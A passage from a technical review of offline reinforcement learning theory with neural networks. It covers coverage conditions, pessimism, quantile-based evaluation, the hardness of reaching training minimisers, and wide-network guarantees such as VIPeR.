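| 5,000 | 64.6 ± 2.0 | 63.5 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 2.8 | 60.0 ± 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 66.0 ± 1.3 | 66.5 ± 1.7 | 67.0 ± 1.8 | 68.0 ± 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 65.1 ± 1.0 | 65.1 ± 1.2 | 65.0 ± 1.6 | 65.1 ± 2.0 |

The mixed data came from a policy that was 80% target policy and 20% random. Resolution made little difference in either case. Ji and colleagues take this as confirmation that the intrinsic dimension governs the error.

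The first two columns are weak evidence for this. If the function class contained only constants, each regression would return the mean reward at its step plus the constant for the next step, and the final estimate would be the sum of the mean rewards. When the data come from the target policy, this sum is an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate of the policy's value and does not use the pictures. With mixed data, the same method would estimate the mixed policy's value instead, so only the last two columns can show whether the networks learned anything from the pictures. The networks for the two resolutions also had different filter sizes and learning rates. The paper describes each state as a single picture, but a picture shows only the positions of the cart and pole, not their velocities, so it does not determine the state.

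### The restricted χ²-divergence

The coverage factor c in the bound replaces √κ. As in the linear case, the value error is the sum over steps of the average regression error, eₕ = Q̂ₕ − T^πQ̂ₕ₊₁, under the policy. So it is enough to know how much larger the average of an error function can be under the policy's distribution q than its root-mean-square under the data distribution μ. For a class 𝒬 that contains all possible errors, Ji and colleagues define the restricted χ²-divergence as

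χ²_𝒬(q, μ) = sup over f in 𝒬 of (E_q[f])² / E_μ[f²] − 1.

It follows directly that |E_q[eₕ]| ≤ √(1 + χ²_𝒬) ‖eₕ‖_μ, and c is the average of √(1 + χ²_𝒬) over the H steps. For a linear class, 1 + χ²_𝒬 has the same form as Duan and Wang's m. (The printed proof applies this inequality to the absolute value of the error, which need not belong to 𝒬. Keeping the signs, as in the expansion for linear classes, gives the same bound without this problem.)

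For example, suppose the state is a patient's temperature, recorded to a tenth of a degree. In the data, half the readings are below 37 degrees, and 99.9% end in an even digit. Under the new policy, 70% are below 37, and 99.9% end in an odd digit because the clinic has changed thermometers. If the last digit is independent of the rest, the largest density ratio is (0.7 × 0.999)/(0.5 × 0.001), or about 1,400. The ordinary χ²-divergence, which allows every function f, is about 1,160. But if the functions in 𝒬 only distinguish temperatures below 37 from the rest, the last digit doesn't matter, and

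1 + χ²_𝒬 = 0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5 = 1.16.

The coverage factor is then 1.08, compared with √κ ≈ 37.

This advantage does not carry over to the theorem's class 𝒬, which contains every sum of a Besov function and a network. Multiplying f by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so a limit on the Besov norm would not rule out any shape of function. Smooth functions can also approximate any square-integrable function, including the density ratio. The supremum is therefore the ordinary χ²-divergence, although the paper describes 𝒬 as a small class that adapts to the intrinsic dimension. A proof could gain more by disregarding errors that are already small on average over the data, since a smooth function of a given size cannot be confined to an arbitrarily small region. It would also have to limit how steep the fitted networks can be.

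The ordinary χ²-divergence still improves on the density ratio. If a policy spends 0.1% of its time in a region that makes up a millionth of the data, κ is at least 1,000. If the two distributions otherwise agree, 1 + χ² is only about 2. Ji and colleagues also give the example of two Gaussian distributions with identity covariance and means μ₁ and μ₂. Their density ratio is unbounded, but their χ²-divergence is exp(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²) − 1. The divergence is about 1.7 if the means are 1 apart, but about 22,000 if they differ by 1 in each of ten coordinates.

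Their comparison with Nguyen-Tang and colleagues somewhat overstates the gain, because it gives the density ratio in the earlier sample complexity an exponent of 2 + 2D/α, while the exponent in Nguyen-Tang and colleagues' theorem is 1 + D/α.

### Pessimism and the coverage of one policy

These results concern evaluation. Learning with LSVI requires coverage of all policies, because the maximum in the targets can pick overestimated values at poorly covered pairs. Pessimism means preferring policies whose value the data support. Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method that gives every policy the lowest score consistent with the data and selects the policy with the highest such score:

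maximise over π the minimum over f of (1/n) Σᵢ [f(sᵢ,π) − f(sᵢ,aᵢ)].

Here f(s,π) is the average of f(s,a) over actions a drawn from π. The minimum is over networks f that nearly satisfy f = T^πf on the data, meaning that their estimated squared Bellman error is at most ε. The score estimates how much better the policy's actions are than the logged ones.

In the two-state example without the row for "go" in B, the value of going from B can be anything from 0 to 5. A policy that goes in A and stays in B does not use this value, and it scores 0.12. A policy that goes in both states also scores 0.12 if the unknown value is 5, but −0.30 if it is 0. The method compares the policies by their lowest scores, so it chooses to stay in B, which is optimal.

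The usual argument for pessimism needs coverage of only one good policy. The true Q-function of the learned policy is one of the functions in its minimum, so its score cannot exceed its true improvement over the logged actions, apart from statistical error. The learned policy also has the highest score, so its true improvement is at least the score of any comparison policy. If the data cover what the comparison policy visits, that score is close to the comparison policy's own true improvement. (Ensembles of networks fitted to perturbed data are another way to be pessimistic.)

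Wu and colleagues use fully connected ReLU networks of limited width and depth, without a sparsity constraint, for both the policy and the value function. They assume that policy densities and value functions are Hölder smooth and that T^π maps every value network into the smooth class. The learned policy's pessimistic score then falls short of the best attainable one by at most

C₁ n^(−α⋆/(2α⋆+D)) (ln n)^(2+1/ν) + C₂√ε, where α⋆ = α min(α, 1),

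on average over datasets. For α ≥ 1 this is the ordinary regression rate, up to logarithms. However, C₁ and C₂ depend on the density ratio of the learned policy as well as on the ratios of policies near the one the method would choose with unlimited data. The theorem therefore does not reduce the requirement to one policy fixed in advance, and nobody can check it before running the method.

The exponent ν comes from the treatment of dependent data. Wu and colleagues assume a stationary sequence rather than independent draws. For suitably scaled functions of the past and of an observation m steps later, the correlation is at most c·exp(−b m^ν). A concentration inequality for such sequences adds only logarithmic factors, but it holds only with at least e^(3/b) transitions. If b = 0.1 and ν = 1, so that correlations fade over about ten steps, that minimum is about 10 trillion.

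For low-dimensional data, the bound uses the Minkowski dimension, which is d if covering the data with balls of radius r takes about r^(−d) balls. Unlike the manifold dimension, it also applies to irregular sets such as fractals. The dimension in the rate becomes a multiple of d/λ², where λ is between 0 and 1 and the constant grows as λ approaches 1. If λ = 1/2 and the multiple is 1, an intrinsic dimension of 4 becomes 16 in the rate. For α = 2, halving the error then takes 1,024 times as much data, compared with 16 times if the dimension in the rate were 4.

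The paper describes its constants as polynomial in the dimension, but its approximation lemma uses networks whose width includes a factor of 3ᴰ. The later parameter count omits this factor, which is about 59,000 for ten variables.

The optimisation problem is harder than a single regression in LSVI. The method maximises over policy networks and minimises over value networks, and checking the constraint on f involves another regression, which removes the noise in the targets from the estimated Bellman error. Wu and colleagues assume that the whole problem is solved exactly and leave the analysis of algorithms to future work.

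### Estimating the whole distribution of returns

A clinic may want to know how bad the worst 10% of outcomes would be, as well as the average return. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* adapts LSVI to estimate the entire distribution of discounted returns. Its network f(s,a,τ) takes an additional input τ between 0 and 1 and outputs the τ-quantile of the return. For τ = 0.1, this is the value that the return falls below 10% of the time.

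In each iteration, the method draws an action a′ from the policy and a uniform random number u for each transition, and sets the target to y = r + γfₖ₋₁(s′,a′,u). Since u is uniform, fₖ₋₁(s′,a′,u) is a random draw from the return distribution fitted in the previous iteration. The method then draws another uniform number τ and fits f by minimising the check loss (y − f)(τ − 1[y ≤ f]), where 1[y ≤ f] is 1 if y ≤ f and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is 1 too low has a loss of 0.9 and one that is 1 too high has a loss of 0.1, so the best prediction lies above 90% of the targets. Some earlier methods, such as QR-DQN (a quantile version of DQN), fit a fixed list of quantiles and can only draw targets from that list. Implicit quantile networks, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, already took the quantile level as an input.

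The error analysis follows the same steps as for LSVI. It measures the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average absolute difference between two quantile functions and is never smaller than the difference between the means. With data splitting and N transitions in total, the error is of order

√C_μ H^(3/2) N^(−α/(2α+d)) (ln N)⁴,

plus a term that decays like γ^(K/2) with the number of iterations K. Here d is the number of network inputs, not an intrinsic dimension, and it includes τ. The paper concludes that learning the whole distribution takes no more data than learning the mean. In terms of the rate, it costs one extra dimension. For four state-action variables and a smoothness of 2, halving the error takes 23 times as much data instead of 16. The lower power of H is also misleading, because the constant depends on the cap on the network's output, which has to be of order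 H.

The coverage constant C_μ is the largest ratio, over all return distributions, of the Wasserstein error under the policy's distribution to the error under the data. These return distributions include ones that are wrong only where the policy's visits most exceed the data, so C_μ is a power of the density ratio, although the paper calls it tighter than that ratio.

Unlike a squared loss, a check loss need not grow quadratically around its minimum. The rate above therefore requires the expected check loss to be bounded above and below by multiples of the squared error near the true quantile function, which holds if the targets have a density that is bounded and stays away from zero there. With only the lower bound, the paper proves the slower rate N^(−α/(4α+2d)). The quantile function must also be smooth in τ. The theorem doesn't apply if half the patients survive with a return of 1 and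 half die with a return of 0, because the quantile function then jumps at τ = 1/2.

The theory assumes that each iteration exactly minimises the check loss over the network class, but in practice the method takes gradient steps. One of the paper's experiments illustrates how much this can matter. It compares the quantile method with squared-loss evaluation on a one-step problem, using 3,200 samples and 100 gradient updates for each. With heavy-tailed rewards (a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom), the mean squared error of the value estimate was 0.0113 for squared loss and 0.0009 for the quantile method with 32 draws. With normally distributed rewards, the errors were 0.0038 and 0.0006.

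The first result fits the paper's explanation that the check loss is less sensitive to outliers. The second does not, because normal rewards have few outliers. Averaging 3,200 of these rewards would give an error of about 0.0003. The squared-loss network's error was about 12 times as large, which suggests that most of it came from incomplete training rather than a lack of data.

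## What it means to assume that the minimiser is attainable

Assuming that the minimiser is attainable means assuming both that the network class contains a network with the lowest possible training loss and that the training algorithm finds this network, or one close enough that the difference does not matter. The first claim has a short proof for the sparse ReLU networks in the main theorems. No proof shows that a practical algorithm finds the minimiser, and the LSVI bounds are very sensitive to small errors in the minimisation.

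### Existence with bounded weights

In the sparse ReLU class, the depth and width are fixed, at most s weights are non-zero, every weight lies between −B and B, and no output exceeds H in absolute value. The proof that a minimiser exists takes three steps.

1. Choose which s weights may differ from zero. There are finitely many choices, and for each one the permitted weights form the cube [−B, B]ˢ. The cube is closed and bounded, so it is compact.
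2. The network's output at any input is a continuous function of the weights, since it consists of sums, products and max(u, 0). The weights that respect the output cap at every input therefore form a closed subset of the cube, which is again compact. It is not empty, because it contains the all-zero network.
3. The training loss is a finite average of squared differences, so it is also continuous in the weights. A continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum. Each choice of non-zero weights thus has a best network, and the best of these finitely many networks is a global minimiser.

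*Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) uses the same argument for networks with bounded weights, but takes a finite union over architectures instead of the union over sparsity patterns.

The proof gives no usable method for finding a minimiser. If 1,000 of 100,000 weights may be non-zero, the number of possible patterns of non-zero weights has more than 2,400 digits, and each pattern still requires solving a non-convex problem. The minimiser may not be unique, as with the deleted row in the two-state example, but the statistical theorems hold for every minimiser.

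### What goes wrong without a weight limit

The limit on the weights is essential to this proof. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, show that networks of a fixed size can converge in mean square to a function that no network of that size computes. For example, suppose a treatment has reward 1 if the dose is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Let x be the dose relative to the threshold, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The network

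k max(x, 0) − k max(x − 1/k, 0)

rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1/k. Its mean-squared distance from the reward function is 1/(6k), which falls towards zero as k grows. No network reaches zero, because networks are continuous and the reward function jumps. Petersen and colleagues prove that whenever a function has no best approximation, the weights of any sequence of networks approaching the lowest error must grow without limit. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) draws the same conclusion for norms that also measure derivatives.

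A best approximation can also fail to exist when the target is continuous. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (2026) constructs a continuous function on a square that has no best mean-square approximation by networks with two hidden layers, one with two units and one with a single unit.

These examples concern the average error over a whole region, whereas LSVI minimises an average over finitely many transitions. A steep enough ramp fits the threshold reward exactly at any finite set of doses. But Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019), in *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, give an example with only six data points in which no minimiser exists. Their network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs. It can serve as a Q-network for two actions, with one output for each action. The dataset then has six states and a transition for each action in each state:

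| State | Target, action 1 | Target, action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | −4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

(Shifting and rescaling the targets to lie between 0 and 1 would make no difference, because the output layer can shift and rescale too.)

For any k > 0, we can choose hidden weights so that the two units output u = max(−t, 0) and v = max(t, 0) at a state (t, 0), and u = 2k and v = k at the state (1, 1). If the network returns u − 2v for action 1 and v/k for action 2, its values for action 1 are exact. Its values for action 2 are wrong only at (1, 0) and (2, 0), by 1/k and 2/k, so the sum of squared errors is 5/k², which approaches zero as k grows.

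An exact fit is impossible. The targets for action 2 are constant on the first five states but not on the sixth. On those five states, one hidden output must therefore be a linear function of the other plus a constant, so the values for action 1 depend on a single ReLU. No single ReLU can produce 2, 1, 0, −2, −4 at equally spaced points. If the weights are bounded, a minimiser exists, but its loss is positive and depends on the bound.

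For networks with sigmoid or hyperbolic-tangent units, Lim and colleagues prove that this failure occurs for a set of targets with positive volume, so it is not confined to exceptional cases. They could not prove the same for ReLU. The LSVI theorems for sparse ReLU networks all bound the weights, which avoids the problem. A standard training run without such a bound is not guaranteed to avoid it.

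### How hard is the minimiser to find?

Gradient descent can miss the global minimiser even when a network has only one weight. Let f(x) = max(wx, 0), and suppose the data are a target of 0.9 at x = −1 and a target of 1 at x = 1. No w fits both points, because the output is zero at x = −1 when w is positive and at x = 1 when w is negative. The global minimiser is w = 1, with an average loss of 0.405. If gradient descent starts from w = −0.1 and takes small steps, the point at x = 1 contributes no gradient. The weight therefore converges to −0.9, where the loss is 0.5 and the optimisation gap η is 0.095.

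For some MDPs, LSVI involves difficult regressions. If Q₀ = 0, the targets in the first round are the rewards, which can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Every ordinary regression problem with targets between 0 and 1 is therefore the first round of LSVI for some MDP, so results on the difficulty of training networks also apply to LSVI.

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2021), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, prove that finding the best single ReLU for a dataset is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it for every dataset in polynomial time unless P = NP. With two or more hidden units, the problem is NP-hard even when some network of that size fits the data perfectly. Under a plausible complexity assumption, even finding a ReLU whose average loss is within η of the minimum takes time exponential in 1/η² in the worst case. This lower bound applies to algorithms that must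 return a ReLU. Algorithms that may return other kinds of function can be faster, but a statistical bound for the original class does not cover their output.

In these results, the number of inputs can grow. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that two inputs are enough for NP-hardness if the number of hidden units can grow. If both numbers are fixed and the network has one hidden layer and one output, an earlier algorithm by Arora and colleagues finds the global minimiser in polynomial time. It takes roughly n^(inputs × hidden units) steps, where n is the number of transitions. With four inputs, ten hidden units and a million transitions, that is about 10²⁴⁰.

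*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2023) shows that deciding whether a network with two inputs and two outputs can fit a dataset is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. Most complexity theorists believe that problem is harder than those in NP. For some datasets of rational numbers, every optimal network has irrational weights, so a computer that stores weights to finitely many digits can only approximate one. An approximation is enough if a small η is acceptable, but the result does not cover how hard it is to reach a small η.

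The sparsity limit adds another difficulty. Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding an accurate linear fit with the fewest non-zero weights is NP-hard. For sparse networks, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues suggest a method by Louizos and colleagues, which attaches a random on-off gate to every weight and penalises the expected number of open gates. Gradient descent can then adjust the gate probabilities. But this method replaces the original problem with a smoothed, penalised one and is not guaranteed to reach the constrained minimum.

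These hardness proofs show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds the minimiser for every dataset. But they all construct special datasets, and they do not show that training is hard when the targets are a smooth function plus noise, as the LSVI theorems assume. They also limit the number of hidden units, and training often becomes easier when the network has many more units than it needs. Any justification of the attainable-minimiser assumption therefore has to use some property of the data or of the network.

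### The cost of a near-miss

The effect of η on one regression follows from a short calculation. Write g = T⋆Qₖ₋₁ for the regression target and f⋆ for the best network in the class. With unlimited fresh data, the expected loss of a network f is ‖f − g‖²_μ plus a constant noise variance. If training returns a network f̂ whose loss is η higher than that of f⋆, the variance cancels and

‖f̂ − g‖²_μ = ‖f⋆ − g‖²_μ + η, so ‖f̂ − g‖_μ ≤ ‖f⋆ − g‖_μ + √η.

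The square root appears because a squared loss is flat near its minimum. An error of 0.01 raises the loss by only 0.0001.

With finite data, the constant is slightly larger. For sparse ReLU networks, Kolomeytsev (2026) proves in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* that an optimisation gap of η adds at most √(2η) to the expected one-step error.

Propagation then multiplies the one-step error by √κ/(1−γ) for evaluation and by 2γ√κ/(1−γ)² for learning. The table shows the result for κ = 4, with a constant of 1 in front of √η and rewards scaled so that the largest possible value is 1.

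| Task and discount factor | Multiplier | Bound for η = 10⁻⁴ | η needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, γ = 0.9 | 20 | 0.2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning, γ = 0.9 | 360 | 3.6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Evaluation, γ = 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning, γ = 0.99 | 39,600 | 396 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |

A bound of 3.6 is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. The requirement in the last row is too small to observe in single-precision arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers around a loss of 0.04 are about 4 × 10⁻⁹ apart.

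These are upper bounds, and the actual loss can be far smaller. In the two-state example, if the observed frequencies are the true probabilities and the largest value is scaled to 1, the optimal values in A are 0.67 for going and 0.57 for staying. Each state-action pair makes up at least a fifth of the data, so if every regression has an optimisation gap of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, no entry in the table is off by more than √(5 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.009 in any round. Over many rounds, these errors accumulate to at most 0.046, which is less than half the difference between going and staying. The greedy policy therefore remains optimal and its loss is zero, whereas the learning bound with κ = 5 allows a loss of 0.37.

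An optimisation gap can even reduce the error. In the second round, the minimiser's value for "go" in A is 0.48, based on one success in two attempts. If "go" succeeds with probability 0.7, the correct value is 0.61. A solver that stopped at 0.55 would have a positive η and a better estimate. Stopping early helps here because the minimiser fits the noise, but nobody can tell from the training loss whether the noise raised or lowered the estimate.

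Errors from early rounds fade, so larger gaps are tolerable there. In the evaluation bound with γ = 0.9, a regression 44 rounds before the last has a weight of about 0.01. Since the error grows with √η, a gap there can be 10,000 times as large as one in the last round and add the same error to the bound. It therefore makes sense to train the final networks most carefully. For problems with a fixed number of steps H, Kolomeytsev proves that only the last H−1 updates contribute to the bound.

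Kolomeytsev's method, deep V-learning, fits a function of the state alone and chooses actions with a separate predictive model. The paper shows that the expected policy loss goes to zero as the sample grows, assuming that η and the rate of random exploration go to zero and that the method scores actions exactly. This theorem uses fresh transitions from a simulator that can start in any chosen state, so it does not cover a reused offline dataset. For stochastic gradient descent on a replay buffer, the paper lists errors that must vanish, including the fitting error, but does not prove that training makes them vanish.

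### Convergence theorems for much wider networks

Some theorems guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues cite four papers with such theorems, by Du and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, and Nguyen, but add the condition that "the L₀ constraint is relaxed", meaning that the number of non-zero weights is no longer limited. But the class has a small covering number because of that limit.

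The cited theorems require very wide networks. A network with enough hidden units can fit all n targets exactly after only small changes to its random starting weights, and gradient descent drives the training loss to zero. Nguyen's 2021 proof requires one layer whose width grows at least in proportion to n, and earlier proofs required a width of order n⁸ in every hidden layer.

For the sparse class, by contrast, the minimum loss is well above zero when the targets are noisy. In the earlier example with a million transitions, the sparse networks have about 1,000 non-zero weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is too few to match a million noisy targets, and the lowest training loss is close to the variance of the noise. A wide network with zero loss has also fitted the noise.

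The wide network satisfies the first inequality of the statistical proof, because its training loss is lower than that of every sparse network. The next step fails because the noise term is too large. This term is roughly the number of free weights divided by n, which is about 0.001 for the sparse class but 1 or more for a network with at least one weight per transition. When values lie between 0 and 1, no squared error can exceed 1, so the resulting bound is trivial. The covering-number argument therefore gives no guarantee for the wide networks in the convergence theorems. Those theorems also do not cover the sparse networks in the statistical guarantee.

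Nguyen-Tang and colleagues present the difference in size as an advantage of their result. Their theorem needs a width of order n^(2/5), while their separate neural tangent kernel analysis needs n¹⁰. For a million transitions, ignoring constants, these are about 250 units and 10⁶⁰ units. They describe their network as "thinner" than overparameterised ones and attribute its ability to generalise to its sparsity. This explains why they restrict the class, but the convergence theorems they cite do not cover the restricted class. Training a wide network and then deleting most of its weights would not solve this problem, because the pruned network is a new function whose η is again unknown.

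Wide networks can generalise well despite having more weights than data points. Proving this requires analysing the functions that gradient descent selects, which is possible when the network behaves almost like a linear model.

### Maximising over actions

Policy learning contains another optimisation, over actions. Each target requires the maximum of Qₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ, a) over a, and the final greedy policy requires the same maximisation in every state it visits. Fan and colleagues assume finitely many actions, so the program can evaluate the network for each action and keep the largest value. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues allow continuous actions but still write the maximum as if it could be computed exactly.

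A fitted network is generally not concave in the action, so a local search can stop at the wrong peak. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network's output meet given linear conditions. Finding an exact maximum is therefore NP-hard in general. LSVI needs one maximum for every transition in every round, or 100 million for a million transitions and 100 rounds. For a robot arm with six joints, a grid search with ten settings per joint takes a million network evaluations per maximum, and its accuracy still depends on how steep the network is between grid points.

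If the search finds an action whose value is within τ of the maximum in every state, every target is too low by at most γτ, and so is the function that the regression estimates. The errors in the targets add at most 2γτ/(1−γ)² to the policy's loss, and choosing actions inexactly afterwards adds at most τ/(1−γ). Both bounds are proportional to τ, not to its square root. For γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001, they are 0.18 and 0.01, whereas a training gap η of the same size could add as much as 11 to the bound. However, the search error always lowers the targets, so more data do not average it out. Policy evaluation avoids this problem because its targets use the given policy's actions.

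When each action is an entire curve, Lin and colleagues do not search separately for each next state. In each round, their algorithm looks for one policy π that maximises the average

(1/n) Σᵢ Q(s′ᵢ, π(s′ᵢ))

minus a penalty that favours smooth policies. The solver error in their bound is the amount by which π falls short of the best value of this objective.

A policy's average shortfall can be small even when its shortfall in a few states is large. Let g(s) be the difference in value between the best action in state s and the policy's action there. Since g lies between 0 and H, its mean square is at most H times its mean. An average shortfall of τ can therefore come with a root-mean-square shortfall as large as √(Hτ), which brings back the square root. Even with a perfect solver, the smooth class may also contain no policy that is best in every state. If the resulting average shortfall is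 Δ, it adds a term of order √Δ to the rates that Lin and colleagues derive.

After M rounds, their main theorem bounds the loss of the learned policy by

a + C[(γC_B)ᴹ + ε_Q + ε_π].

Here a is the value lost by limiting the size of the smooth policies, and C_B measures how much one transition can magnify an error. ε_Q bounds the error of the regressions, and ε_π bounds the root-mean-square shortfall of the policy search. The constant C does not depend on the amount of data or on M, provided that γC_B is below 1.

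They tested the method on a pendulum, where each action is a torque curve over a short interval. As the data increased from 2,000 to 32,000 transitions, the average normalised value rose from 0.587 to 0.702, compared with a rise from 0.531 to 0.560 for policies restricted to constant torques. Searching over torque curves was therefore worthwhile even with an imperfect solver, but the size of the search error cannot be determined from these values.

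In deep V-learning, the corresponding error comes from the predictive model that scores the actions. Kolomeytsev constructs a three-step problem in which every regression is exact and the scores are off by at most e. However long training continues, the policy's loss stays above a level that can be made arbitrarily close to 2γe. With γ = 0.9, e = 0.05 and a largest reward of 1, that level is about 0.09.

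This error can change the chosen action only in states where the two best actions differ in value by at most 2e, so it does less harm on average when such near-ties are rare. If the probability of a difference below u is at most of order u^ν, the root-mean-square error from choosing actions is of order e^(1+ν/2). For ν = 2, halving e divides that root-mean-square error by four. Likewise, an optimisation gap η in the regression can change a decision only where its effect on the values exceeds the difference between the actions, which is why it did no harm in the two-state example.

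### Should statistics and optimisation be separate?

Separating the two questions has several advantages. A theorem about exact minimisers gives the amount of data that would suffice if training were perfect. If that is more data than one can obtain, a better optimiser will not make the guarantee usable. LSVI also becomes a sequence of K calls to a regression solver, so any advance in regression carries over to reinforcement learning. The same proof can apply to trees, kernels and networks, with a different covering number for each. One can also add η to a finished bound without redoing the proof.

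η is usually unknown. Training the same network from ten random starts can show that one run has a gap, if another reaches a lower loss, but it cannot show that the best run is near the minimum. The weights can't be used to measure the gap either. Petersen and colleagues prove that two networks can compute almost the same function even when no weights that produce the first function are close to any that produce the second. Training can therefore reach a nearly minimal loss with weights far from the optimal ones, where small gradients can also slow it down. For some two-layer networks, an equivalent convex problem provides a certificate of how close the loss is to the minimum, but the sparse deep class has no such certificate.

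A more basic objection is that the training algorithm chooses among functions with equal or nearly equal loss. For a small class with good data coverage, this choice is harmless, because the theorem guarantees that all minimisers are close to the target on average over the data. If the network can fit every target exactly, however, the class contains both good and useless functions with zero loss. The result then depends on the starting weights, the step size and the stopping time, none of which appears in the definition of a minimiser.

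In LSVI, this choice also affects the later regressions. In the one-weight network, exact and trained LSVI can produce different functions. With targets of 0.9 on the left and 1 on the right, the global minimiser is w = 1. If the next round's targets are 1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, the global minimiser jumps to w = −1, and the fitted value on the right drops from 1 to 0. Gradient descent started from the previous weight moves the weight only from 1 to 0.9. Its loss is 0.095 above the minimum, but its fitted function changes much less between rounds than the exact one does.

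This kind of jump also occurs in other cases. Petersen and colleagues cite a result by Kainen and colleagues that for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of units, the best approximation cannot depend continuously on the target, even when it always exists. A theorem about exact minimisers remains valid because it bounds the error of every regression regardless of the previous network. But it describes a sequence of functions that practical training may never produce. To cover the trained sequence, a theorem needs either a bound on η for every target that training can produce or a direct analysis of how gradient descent fits those targets.

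## Wide networks trained by gradient descent

VIPeR (Value Iteration with Perturbed Rewards) is a version of LSVI whose guarantee accounts for how training changes the network's weights, so it does not assume that each regression returns a global minimiser. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2023) state the guarantee for networks with one hidden layer, which must be so wide that training barely changes any single weight. The network then behaves almost like a linear model, on which gradient descent provably approaches the minimiser.

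### Pessimism from random noise

The setting is N logged episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, so no value exceeds H. A vector x of length 1 with d entries encodes the state and action. The network is

f(x; W) = (1/√m) Σᵢ bᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0),

where m is the width. Training changes the hidden weights wᵢ and leaves the output signs bᵢ = ±1 at their random initial values. The random starting weights W₀ come in pairs with opposite signs, so the untrained network outputs zero everywhere.

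VIPeR works backwards from the last step of the episode. At step h it does the following.

1. For each transition in the batch for step h, compute the target r + V(s′), where V is the value function already fitted for step h+1.
2. Make M copies of the targets and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy.
3. For each copy, train a network from W₀ by J steps of gradient descent on the squared error plus a penalty proportional to λ‖W + ζ − W₀‖², where ζ is another draw of Gaussian noise.
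4. Let Q(s,a) be the smallest of the M predictions, clipped to a fixed range.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q.

All M networks start from the same weights, so they differ only because of the noise. Their disagreement measures how little information the data contain about a state-action pair. In a linear model with one indicator feature per pair and λ = 1, the predictions at a pair with v visits have a standard deviation of σ/√(v+1). With σ = 0.5 and M = 10, the smallest prediction is on average 0.08 below the mean after 100 visits and 0.77 below it after none. At a pair without data, the noise in the targets has no effect, so all the variation comes from ζ.

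Taking the minimum reduces the coverage that the data need. Let err be the Bellman image of the next step's value function minus the fitted Q. The learned policy π̂ then loses at most

Σₕ E_{π⋆}[errₕ] − Σₕ E_{π̂}[errₕ]

compared with the optimal policy π⋆. If Q never exceeds the Bellman image, all the errors are non-negative and the second sum can only reduce the loss. Only errors along the path of π⋆ remain, so κ has to bound only that policy's visits. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the same kind of bound for pessimistic value iteration with any regression method.

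Each network has a 16% chance of predicting at least one standard deviation below the mean at a given state-action pair. For every pair at every step to have at least one network that predicts this low, with probability 1 − δ, the number of networks per step, M, has to be about 5.8 ln(H|S||A|/δ), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With a million pairs, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, M is about 111.

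### Why a very wide network is almost linear

The gradient of the output with respect to wᵢ is bᵢx/√m if unit i is active (wᵢ·x > 0) and zero otherwise. Suppose training has to raise the output at one input by 1. The smallest weight change that does this moves each active unit's weight vector by about 2/√m. For m = 10,000 this is 0.02, compared with a starting length of about 1.

The output at x is exactly linear in the weights as long as no unit switches between active and inactive at x. With 16 inputs, about 6% of the units start close enough to the boundary that moving their weights by 0.02 could switch them. At a width of a million, the weights move by 0.002, and the share falls to 0.6%.

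Near W₀ the network is therefore close to g(x)ᵀ(W − W₀), where g(x) is the gradient at W₀. This is a linear model with md features, which the random initialisation fixes before training begins. As m grows, the inner product g(x)ᵀg(x′) approaches the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which for this network is

K(x,x′) = x·x′ (π − θ)/(2π),

where π is the number and θ is the angle between x and x′.

The formulas for linear LSVI apply with g in place of φ, so the uncertainty at x is √(g(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹g(x)), where Λ = λI + Σᵢ g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ. The proof compares the trained network with a linear model trained for the same number of steps, then the trained linear model with its exact minimiser, and finally that minimiser with the Bellman image. It does not need to show that the network reaches the global minimum of its own loss.

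A bound that grew with the number of features would be useless here, because md far exceeds the number of transitions n in a regression. The effective dimension replaces it:

d̃ = ln det(I + 𝐊/λ) / ln(1 + n/λ),

where 𝐊 is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the data points. It measures roughly how many independent directions the data occupy in feature space. If 𝐊 has only ten non-zero eigenvalues, d̃ is at most about ten, whatever the width.

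### The guarantee and its conditions

The theorem sets λ = 1 + 1/n and σ of order H√d̃. The step size is at most of order 1/n, and J is of order n ln(nH√d̃). With n = 1,000, H = 10 and d̃ = 10, this means about 10,000 steps of size 0.001, ignoring constants. With high probability the learned policy then loses at most

C κ H^(5/2) d̃/√N,

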